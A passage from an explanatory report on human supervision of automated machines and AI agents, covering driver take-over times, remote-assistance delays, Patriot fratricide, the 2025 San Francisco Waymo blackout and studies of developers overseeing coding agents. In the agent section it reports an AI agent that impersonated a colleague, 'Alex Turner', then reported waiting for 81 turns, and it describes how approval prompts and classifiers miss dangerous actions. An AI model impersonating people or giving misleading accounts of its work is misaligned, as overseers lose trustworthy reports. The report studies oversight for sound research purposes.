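|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | The picture travels to the office | 0.25 |
| Noticing | The contractor sees the spray bending sideways | 8 |
| Orienting | The contractor opens a map and finds the pond | 6 |
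| Deciding | The contractor chooses to pause the machine | 3 |
| Acting | The contractor finds the button and presses it | 1.5 |
| Signal delay | The command travels to the sprayer | 0.25 |

The total is 19 seconds, so the contractor succeeds with one second to spare. A faster connection would save at most the half second that the signals take. An alarm for changes in the wind could save several seconds. But if the contractor spends the first five seconds looking at another sprayer, the command arrives too late.

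### How quickly do drivers take over?

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies in which people had to take control of a self-driving car. They defined take-over time as the time from the car's request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. This includes everything in the table except signal delay, which is negligible for someone sitting in the car.

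The studies, nearly all in simulators, produced 520 average take-over times. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 110 km/h travels about 83 metres. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The drivers in the slowest group had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

| Change | Effect on average take-over time |
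|---|---|
| A longer time budget | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Having had closed eyes beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
| A sound instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes and sound come from five or fewer studies each. Because drivers react faster with practice, many experiments probably underestimate how long they would take on the road, where a real emergency may be their first.

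A designer needs to allow more than the average of 2.72 seconds, because crashes depend on the slowest drivers and the average leaves out anyone who never responded. Suppose take-over times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of one second, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. One driver in a thousand would then need more than 7.7 seconds. According to one review cited by Zhang and colleagues, less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, while another considers ten seconds adequate. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis can't establish a safe time budget.

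Drivers who take over quickly may also do it badly. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that faster take-overs went with harder braking and steering, more wandering within the lane and moderately more crashes. This doesn't show that hurrying causes crashes, since a sudden emergency produces both a quick response and a high risk. Greater urgency went with faster responses in the larger of the two analyses but slower responses in the smaller one. In both, drivers with more time took longer to respond, presumably because they used some of it to check their mirrors and work out what was happening.

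### Signal delay

Signal delay affects both the picture a remote supervisor sees and the response the machine receives. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how long a signal takes to travel one way between their cars and remote staff.

| Company | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140, at worst 500 |
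| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to the car |
| Zoox | At worst 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figures given |

Waymo describes its own figures as medians, so half of its signals take longer.

Delay is a serious problem for someone steering a moving car remotely. If signals take 250 milliseconds each way, the car responds to the wheel half a second after the event that prompted the driver to turn it. At 50 km/h, the car travels about seven metres in that time. The driver is also correcting for a position the car has already left, so they may steer too far, see the result late and then steer too far the other way. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car themselves, but only at up to 10 miles per hour, at which it travels just over two metres in half a second.

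Connection delay matters much less when a car is standing still and waiting for advice. If an agent takes ten seconds to understand the scene and answer, a half-second round trip makes the wait 5 per cent longer. The answer may still be out of date when it arrives, because a cyclist may have ridden into the gap the car was going to use. Most of that risk comes from the agent's ten seconds, so even with a fast connection the car has to check the gap itself before it moves.

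Markey's office argues that every millisecond counts when a car in a dangerous situation needs guidance, and notes that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance unsafe. Every millisecond does matter for a car that can't stop safely without help. But if a company relies on remote advice in that case, network delay is the smaller problem, because even a very quick agent needs a few seconds to think. For a car that can wait safely, it would be more useful to know how long requests wait before an agent looks at them.

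### A veto over a missile

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen (*Preventing “Fratricide”*, MIT Technology Review, 2005). The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. It can work with a person in the loop (semi-automatic mode) or on the loop (automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator halts it). The operator can still abort a missile after launch.

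Hawley, an engineering psychologist, worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years and led a study of the two incidents for the army. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he explains that the army used the automatic mode because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to take part in every step of shooting them down. He gives no figure in seconds, but a missile detected 60 kilometres away and approaching at 1.5 kilometres per second would arrive in 40 seconds. The Patriot's own missile needs some of that time to reach it, so the operator may have only a few seconds to veto the launch.

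Using the veto was also risky. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the crew had reason to think they were the target. If the threat had been real, halting the shot could have killed them, and they had very little time to make sure it was not.

After the Tornado was lost, commanders had the batteries keep their launchers on standby, which stopped the automatic mode from firing and gave people time to check each shot first. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so one of them fired as soon as its launcher was ready. The interceptor had no ballistic missile to hit, and it struck the F-18 instead.

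More time might have saved the Tornado, but the second case is less clear. The officer either didn't know or had forgotten that his order would start an engagement, so even with an extra minute he might not have seen any need for a veto. An army board recommended a reprimand because he had not ended the engagement after the launch. Hawley considers this hindsight and doubts that the crew ever knew they were shooting at an aircraft.

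Hawley thinks the crews needed three things they didn't have. First, they needed to accept that the system could be wrong, but the army had taught them to trust it without question. Second, they needed expertise, which comes from long practice on difficult cases, but after the 1991 Gulf War the army had cut training and used less experienced crews. The training they did get was largely rote drills. Third, they needed a system that its developers had tested with real operators early enough to change the design. In automatic mode, the Patriot had few "decision leverage points", places where an operator could influence how it chose its targets without switching it off.

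Expertise would have helped with time as well as judgement, because an experienced operator can recognise a doubtful track sooner, but it can't delay an enemy missile's arrival. Better leverage points could have let operators make some decisions earlier, in calmer conditions. For example, an operator might have told the system before the battle to treat any track in a certain corridor as friendly until someone confirmed otherwise.

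Some caution is reasonable because Hawley is telling a personal story in which he turns out to have been right. But he had put his warnings in a 1992 paper, and a senior member of the army's investigation told him that it had predicted everything that happened. A Pentagon advisory panel similarly concluded, according to SpaceNews, that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets. It also blamed poor equipment for identifying friendly aircraft, a problem that more alert crews could not have fixed.

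Giving people a greater role can make a system too slow. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force required Patriot crews to get its permission for every shot. Hawley writes that this effectively took the Patriot out of the fight, because crews often have no time to ask permission to shoot at a ballistic missile. He also accepts that a crew facing many missiles at once may have to let the machine work with little interference, because they could not keep up if they tried to check every shot.

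### How many machines?

Roboticists call the number of machines that one person can supervise the "fan-out". A common estimate uses two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with it when it does need attention:

machines per person = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The formula works because the person can deal with other machines while the first one runs by itself. If each machine can run for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the person can deal with nine others before the first needs help again, and so can supervise ten. If bad weather cuts neglect time to two minutes, the person can supervise only three. These figures, like the others in this part, are illustrative.

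A company that has given someone ten machines can't take seven away when the weather changes. The person then goes round all ten, spending a minute on each. In each ten-minute round, a machine works for two minutes, receives attention for one and waits for seven.

Interaction time should include the time the person needs to get oriented. Suppose the one minute covers only giving instructions, and the person needs another 30 seconds to remember what the machine was doing. The number of machines one person can supervise in good weather then falls from ten to seven.

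Even the corrected formula gives a maximum rather than a sensible workload, because it assumes that the machines take turns. Real machines need help at irregular times. If neglect time and interaction time vary at random (following an exponential distribution) around averages of nine minutes and one minute, queueing theory gives these results:

| Machines | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait before each interaction |
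|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 0.5 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 2 minutes |
| 15 | 98% | 5.3 minutes |

With ten machines, the person is idle a sixth of the time, yet a machine that needs help waits two minutes on average. An employer might add five machines to use the idle time, but the average wait would then more than double. These waits may be acceptable for sprayers that stop safely until help arrives, but they are too long for a machine that needs help within 20 seconds. An employer therefore needs to know how long a machine can wait as well as how often it needs help.

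In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. If an average request took 30 seconds, the formula implies that each car would have to drive for at least 21 minutes between requests for one agent to keep up. That seems achievable on an ordinary day, especially since some cars will be parked or charging, but Waymo hasn't said how often its cars need help.

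### One ship or three

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested how time and the number of ships affect supervision. The 32 participants, some trained navigators and others video gamers, supervised either one or three simulated ships that mostly ran by themselves. They watched for 5 or 30 minutes before a critical event, then had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with it. Some also had decision-support software.

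Each participant intervened twice. The first time, the automation detected the problem and handed over control. The second time, the participant had to detect the problem and take over without a prompt. Participants performed worse with three ships, with less time or without decision support. The longer watch affected boredom but made only a minor difference to performance.

Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall. This may mean that gamers bring useful skills, such as following several things on a screen. But 32 people spread over five factors are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and a simulated emergency may not require navigators' knowledge of real water. The experiment gives stronger evidence that a person who can handle one ship may not be able to handle three, even though ships are slow. It doesn't show where the limit lies, since nobody supervised two ships or ten.

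### When all the machines need help together

Companies can assign many machines to one person because the machines seldom need help at the same moment. Suppose one person supervises 40 cars, and each car needs one minute of urgent help every 100 hours. While that person is helping one car, the chance that another will start to need help is about 1 in 150. This calculation assumes that the cars need help independently of one another, but a storm or a power cut can make many of them need it at once.

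A team that shares its requests has the same weakness. Suppose 50 agents take 30 seconds over each request. Together they can clear 100 requests a minute, so they keep up when 80 arrive each minute. If an emergency raises the rate to 160 a minute, the queue grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait six minutes for an answer. If the rate then drops back to 80 a minute, the queue shrinks by only 20 a minute and takes half an hour to clear.

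These numbers are also illustrative. In a real fleet, the queue would stop growing once most of the cars were in it, because a waiting car sends no new requests. But waiting cars can block the road and create new problems for the cars behind them.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer.

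Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission in a filing that its cars had no notable trouble with the dark traffic lights for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests to its remote agents rose far above normal, and the agents took longer to answer. Some cars waited at junctions for a reply, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest someone had to fetch the car. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary traffic. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, so most of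 the fleet's encounters with them went well.

A few waits longer than two minutes did harm. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car blocked its way. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. So people who could see that a car was in the way also had to wait.

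Outside experts at first thought the cars had probably lost their mobile connection, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested several possible causes, including that the company had no good way to sort and assign requests when there were too many. Waymo's later account supports the backlog explanation, and the city's records partly fit it, because reports of trouble peaked between 6 and 8 pm. But the backlog can't explain every stranded car, because firefighters had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic near the substation at about 2:20 pm, well before the surge.

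Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If one car is blocking five more, an agent should help that car first, but a system that treats each car separately and takes requests in the order they arrive may leave it until last. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo has since created a kind of triage system.

The agents had seconds or minutes for each request, but the managers who could have withdrawn the fleet had much longer. Waymo detected the first dark traffic lights at noon and began recalling some cars at about 3 pm, because its own depots had lost power. It suspended service almost an hour after the surge in requests began. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the company explained the delay by saying that the electricity supplier's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic and that it wanted passengers to finish their trips.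 Suspending service takes effect slowly when hundreds of cars are already on the road, so managers have to do it before a serious queue of requests builds up.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo now alerts its staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, which should help managers act sooner. The company can also mark an area as blacked out. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo director said the company could now tell its fleet about a regional outage, so that cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

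Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, wanted Waymo to hire more agents and to be able to bring in many more during emergencies. In the illustrative queue, Waymo would need 80 agents instead of 50 to keep up, and it would need the extra 30 within minutes. Those 30 would have little to do on most days and little practice when they were needed. Removing unnecessary requests is cheaper and works immediately.

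The change also removes a human check. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars. If agents almost always answered that the car could go, the confirmations added delay and very little safety. But if agents said no to one request in 50, the cars will now have to recognise those cases by themselves, on streets where the lights are out and other drivers may be behaving erratically. Waymo should be able to tell from its records how often agents said no.

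The instruction about dark lights also helps only in blackouts. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service when several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). In both cases a single event stopped many cars at once, though a backlog of requests may have played no part in either.

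## Do the same limits apply to people supervising AI agents?

Most research on supervision concerns vehicles, aircraft and industrial plants, but many people now supervise AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, reads the result and chooses the next action, sometimes for hours. Programmers were the first to use agents in large numbers, so most of the evidence on supervising agents comes from them.

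### Approve, interrupt or read about it later

A developer who asks an agent to find out why a website is slow can approve each command before the agent runs it, which puts the developer in the loop. They can let the agent run and interrupt it if it goes wrong, which puts them on the loop. Or they can leave it unattended and read a summary afterwards, when they can no longer prevent a mistake but may still be able to undo it.

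Developers can also begin supervising an agent before it starts work. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) set limits on their agents beforehand and worked out plans with them. Many developers combine several methods. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of these, 63 per cent said they required approval or warnings before risky actions, 57 per cent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary, and only 20 per cent said they logged or audited what their agents did.

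Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask for approval before running commands or changing files unless users chose otherwise. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced a new default for individual and team plans. A separate program called a classifier now checks each action, blocks those that look dangerous and lets the rest go ahead. Users who accept this default move from in the loop to on the loop.

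These users have a lot to supervise. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, each message from a user set off around ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. This division of work is close to Sheridan and Hennessy's definition of supervisory control.

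### What counts as the agent's surroundings

A person supervising an AI agent may miss a harmful action if they don't know the agent's environment, which consists of the code it works on, the accounts it can use, the data it can reach and the customs of the organisation. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a table called "customers_old". A developer who has been at the company for ten years knows that the accounts department still uses this table every Friday. A contractor may know the agent much better, but has only the table's name to go on, which makes it look safe to delete.

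*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent changed the name on the chat account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Anyone who knew the staff could have told from the log that the message had gone to the wrong person, but a stranger would have taken it for a message to Alex.

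Some evidence suggests that knowledge of this kind helps, although the evidence is more about knowledge of the task than of the organisation. Anthropic had its model Claude rate each user's expertise at the task from the session transcript. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4 per cent of those run by novices ended in success backed by evidence such as passing tests, compared with 15 per cent of those run by experts. Novices' troubled sessions ended in failure with no code written 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. But Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so some users may have looked like experts because the session went well.

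### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that it does. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Agents can make costly mistakes that advance testing and a look at the final output won't reliably catch, so someone has to supervise them as they work.
2. That person has to follow a large, fast stream of plans, commands and results while also getting their own work done.
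3. People who are tired or overloaded fall back on shortcuts, such as approving whatever sounds convincing.
4. The more work they hand over, the less they practise the skills and judgement that supervision requires.
5. So supervising agents wears down the abilities it depends on.

They add that if developers train agents on users' approvals, hasty approvals may reward agents for work that is easy to approve rather than correct.

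Some of the cited evidence comes from measurements. Studies found that people took a chatbot's fluent style or citations as signs of accuracy, and another study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The rest comes from developers' own reports. One developer called the approval loop "stultifying", and developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues described shortcuts such as treating passed tests as proof that code was correct.

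These measurements mostly concern people writing essays or judging answers, not supervising agents. The developers' reports are about agents, but they can't show how many mistakes the developers missed. Neither tracks the same supervisors for months to see whether they start to catch fewer errors. The claim that supervision causes lasting damage is therefore plausible as an extension of Bainbridge's argument, but it still needs to be tested.

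Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. These are reasons to expect adaptation to be harder, but they don't show that it isn't happening, and experienced users do supervise agents differently from new ones.

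### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared more and less experienced Claude Code users before the default changed. A "turn" is the work the agent does between receiving a message and stopping.

| Measure | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needed no approvals | About 20% | Over 40% |
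| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

One interpretation is that people become complacent and stop checking an agent after seeing it succeed hundreds of times. Anthropic prefers the explanation that experienced users watch for trouble instead of checking every step. The interruptions support this, since people who had stopped paying attention should interrupt less. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of interruptions, and in another 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

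But interruptions are a poor measure of vigilance. Someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one without interrupting. After switching to automatic approval, that person has to interrupt the agent to stop it, so interruptions can rise even if they notice no more problems than before. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks. And the figures leave out every problem that nobody noticed. Interrupting 9 per cent of turns would be good supervision if the agent went wrong in 10 per cent of them, but poor if it went wrong in 30 per cent.

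Both interpretations may be partly right, because people can watch an agent's general direction closely but barely check its individual commands. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans they were shown but only 3 per cent of requests for a single action. Most commands are harmless, so a low rejection rate doesn't in itself show carelessness. But in Wu and colleagues' survey, 61 per cent of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code also said they often approved some kinds of action without looking closely.

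Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70 per cent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear about more problems.

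*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked the behaviour of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes that AI agents proposed to open-source projects in 2025. These reviewers approved 30.1 per cent of changes in the earlier part of their reviewing and 36.8 per cent in the later part. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

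Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust does, because they expect a reviewer with justified trust to keep inspecting just as closely. That doesn't follow, because a reviewer may be right to check less as an agent becomes more reliable, according to Moray's argument about how often to look. Reviewers also have less to comment on when they approve a change, and the agents' code may have improved during the year, which the study could not measure. Researchers need to know how many errors there were to find before they can separate complacency from justified trust.

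### Planted errors

Researchers can test whether supervisors catch errors by planting the errors themselves. In the largest such experiment, Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced the text of one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

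The testers were in the loop and each request prompted them to pay attention, so their job should have been easier than noticing trouble on their own. The decline resembles a vigilance decrement, although each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, on code that wasn't theirs, and had little reason to care if it broke. Developers may do better on their own projects, but they would have to do several times better for approval to be a reliable safeguard.

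Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to support the switch to its classifier. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and people refused only six of the 116 it let through, so they added little as a backup.

A smaller experiment shows that people who do check can still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew Python six short programming tasks to do with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. When they missed one, they rated their confidence that their solution was right at least four out of five in 79 per cent of cases.

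Participants did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases, but their tests produced evidence of the defect in only 35, and in five of those they misread it. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error. Entering a payment and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero, but people can only run that test if they think of refunds.

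Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that programming skill matters more than familiarity with the agents. A visible failure may have made people more careful for a while. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was a faultless task in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence about how quickly the effect fades.

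Reading about an agent's work afterwards can be just as unreliable. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies. In one, people used a web-browsing agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a child's price that it couldn't find, and only three of the users noticed. A list of steps also can't easily show what the agent failed to look for, and in the second study, people often accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps looked reasonable.

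People who watch the screen as an agent works can still miss what it does. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), attentive users lost track of whether the agent was running, had stopped or was waiting for them. Many missed quick actions such as adding an item to a shopping cart. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs. They concentrated on the path the agent took and paid less attention to the rest of the page. They often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, which let them avoid some of the tricks without recognising them. A supervisor who could only stop the agent would have done as well, because abandoning a task on a website usually does little harm.

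Some people do more than stop the agent. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes users who took a few steps themselves to move the task forward when an agent was stuck in a loop. Others realised they wanted a particular brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent shopping for it, and then told the agent which one.

### Which older findings have researchers tested on agents?

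| Older finding | Evidence from people supervising agents |
|---|---|
| People detect fewer problems as a watch goes on | One large experiment, with approvals instead of continuous watching |
| People check less when automation seems reliable | Field data on code reviewers, which justified trust could also explain |
| People can look at a problem without recognising it | Experiments with hidden defects and wrong answers |
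| Familiarity with the environment helps | Indirect evidence from expertise at the task and programming skill |
| Watching leaves people less ready to take over | Analogy with older experiments |
| People recover less well when a more automated system fails | Analogy with older experiments |
| Each extra machine makes supervision harder | Mostly analogy, with some developers' reports |

The biggest gap in the evidence is on how well people can take over from an agent. None of these studies had one group of developers write a program by hand and another watch an agent write it, then asked both groups to repair the same fault without help. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, expect agents to leave military operators with a poorer understanding of the situation and less time to intervene, but they leave assessing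 this to later research.

### How software differs from a sprayer

The analogy with physical machines is closer in some respects than in others.

| | Physical machine | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | A moving machine takes time to stop and may not be safe when it does | The agent can often stop at once, but programs it has started may keep running |
| Records | Sensors capture part of what happened | A log can hold every command and its result |
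| Replaying | Nobody can rerun a crash exactly | People can often repeat a task on a copy of the data |
| Undoing | Herbicide stays in the pond | Saved versions can restore files, but not recall an email |
| Speed | Weight and distance limit the machine | An agent can make many changes in seconds, and several can work at once |
| Legibility | Anyone can see that a car is heading for a wall | A mistake may be visible only to someone who can read the code |

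In the first four rows, the person supervising software mostly has the advantage. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare it before release, and that law, medicine and finance may be harder. In the last two rows, the person supervising a physical machine has the advantage. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69 per cent of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code, and 58 per cent found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents.

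Logs help only a supervisor who has time to read them. Wang and colleagues had an AI model analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of them attempts to answer research questions. In 72 per cent of the runs, the log contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed. But in a typical run of 100 steps, the mistake would come at about step 18 and the visible failure about 67 steps later, so a supervisor who waited for a visible sign would notice the mistake very late.

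Supervisors also can't always rely on undoing an agent's mistakes. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault lay in a plan or rule that the agent would have followed again. Some actions can't be undone. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million agent actions, and Claude labelled 0.8 per cent of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If each action independently had that chance of being irreversible, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55 per cent chance of taking at least one that couldn't be undone.

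### A database migration stopped halfway

A database migration changes how a system stores its data. Suppose an agent is converting an online shop's stored prices from pounds to pence. It first changes the website to read every price as pence. It then multiplies the 60,000 stored prices by 100, in batches of 1,000, one batch every two seconds. A kettle with a stored price of 19.99 is on sale for 20p until the agent converts its price.

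After a minute, the developer supervising the agent sees the 20p kettle and presses stop. The agent has converted 30,000 prices, and the other 30,000 products stay on sale at a hundredth of their proper price. If the developer had done nothing, the problem would have ended a minute later. If the developer now restarts the job from the beginning, the agent will multiply the first 30,000 prices by 100 again, and a £25 toaster will cost £2,500.

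The safe state here is an offline shop. Once the developer has closed it, nobody can buy anything at the wrong price, and the developer has time to read the log, find the last completed batch and have the agent continue from there. But closing the shop won't cancel the sales already made at 20p. Restoring last night's backup and the old website would correct the prices but erase today's orders from the database, while the card payments and confirmation emails would remain.

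*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep running and remember earlier work, points out that such effects often cannot literally be undone because they are in systems the agent does not own. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any way to roll back an agent's changes. Restoring the agent can add to the damage. Wang and colleagues note that a restored agent may repeat actions it has already completed, including payments.

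A better plan would have made the migration safe to stop at any point. The agent could have written the new prices in a separate column and switched the website to that column only at the end. A developer who reviews the plan beforehand has time to think and can insist on this. Once the prices are changing, the developer has to decide within seconds and may need to know something that isn't in the agent's log, for example that the warehouse system copies the price list at six every evening.

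## What would make a supervisor able to intervene?

A louder alarm would not have helped the developer who pressed stop halfway through the price migration. The developer noticed the problem within a minute and acted at once, but chose the wrong action. Each remedy for poor supervision helps meet only some of the five requirements for a successful intervention, so an employer needs to know where interventions fail before choosing a remedy.

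### Finding the weakest step

Suppose that when the sprayer is about to cause harm, the contractor in the distant office notices half the time. Having noticed, they understand what is wrong 80 per cent of the time. Having understood, they choose a useful action and perform it 80 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent of those actions come soon enough. These figures are illustrative. Each probability is conditional on success at the steps before it, so multiplying them gives the chance that the whole intervention works:

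0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.22

The contractor prevents roughly one harmful failure in five, although they do fairly well at every step except noticing. The next table shows how the result changes if only one step improves.

| Step | Chance now | Failures prevented if it rises by ten points | Failures prevented if it never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 50% | 27% | 45% |
| Understanding | 80% | 25% | 28% |
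| Choosing and performing a useful action | 80% | 25% | 28% |
| Being in time | 70% | 26% | 32% |

Improving the weakest step helps most, but even a contractor who noticed everything would prevent fewer than half of the failures. To prevent nine in ten, they would have to succeed about 97 per cent of the time at every step.

A remedy can also affect several steps at once. An early alarm might raise the contractor's chance of noticing a failure to 90 per cent and, by leaving more time, the chance of acting in time to 85 per cent. The contractor would then prevent 49 per cent of failures. But if frequent false alarms led the contractor to misjudge half of the real alarms, that would drop to 31 per cent.

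Supervisors can choose better actions when their controls do more than stop the machine, and they can time those actions better when each person supervises fewer machines. The other remedies mostly help supervisors notice a problem, understand it and carry out their response.

### Giving the job back for ten minutes

People may notice more if they sometimes do the machine's job themselves. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. Participants did three half-hour sessions with the same mix of tasks as in the 1993 complacency experiment, including an engine task run by an automated routine. Halfway through, everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes, then handed it back. In another group, only people who had been monitoring the routine poorly took over. The control groups left the engine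 task to the routine throughout.

All the groups caught few of the routine's failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then did ten minutes of manual work caught significantly more afterward. This would be an easy remedy if it worked reliably, but a later experiment with 60 participants, which also returned the monitoring task to them halfway through, found no significant benefit.

Avril, Cegarra and colleagues measured where people looked during 90 minutes of a similar simulation. When the automation was perfectly reliable, people looked at the automated task less and less over time. Planned spells of manual control made this decline much smaller. That is encouraging, but looking at something doesn't guarantee noticing it, as with the Volvo drivers who hit an obstacle they were looking at.

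Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies of "adaptive automation", which moves tasks between person and machine as circumstances change. On average, adaptive automation improved safety and the handling of failures by about 0.30 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). If scores are normally distributed, the average person with it did better than about 62 per cent of people without it. The gain is modest, and some of it comes from tests of situation awareness, which measure what people knew rather than whether they dealt with a failure.

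There is much less evidence that taking turns preserves skill. None of the 35 studies measured skill over the long term. Two had people do the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference, and the other suggested a slight decline.

Switching control between a person and an automated system could itself harm performance. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had people switch between manual and automated control every ten minutes and found no lasting loss of performance when they took a task back. But only six people tried each version, and ten minutes is too short to lose much skill.

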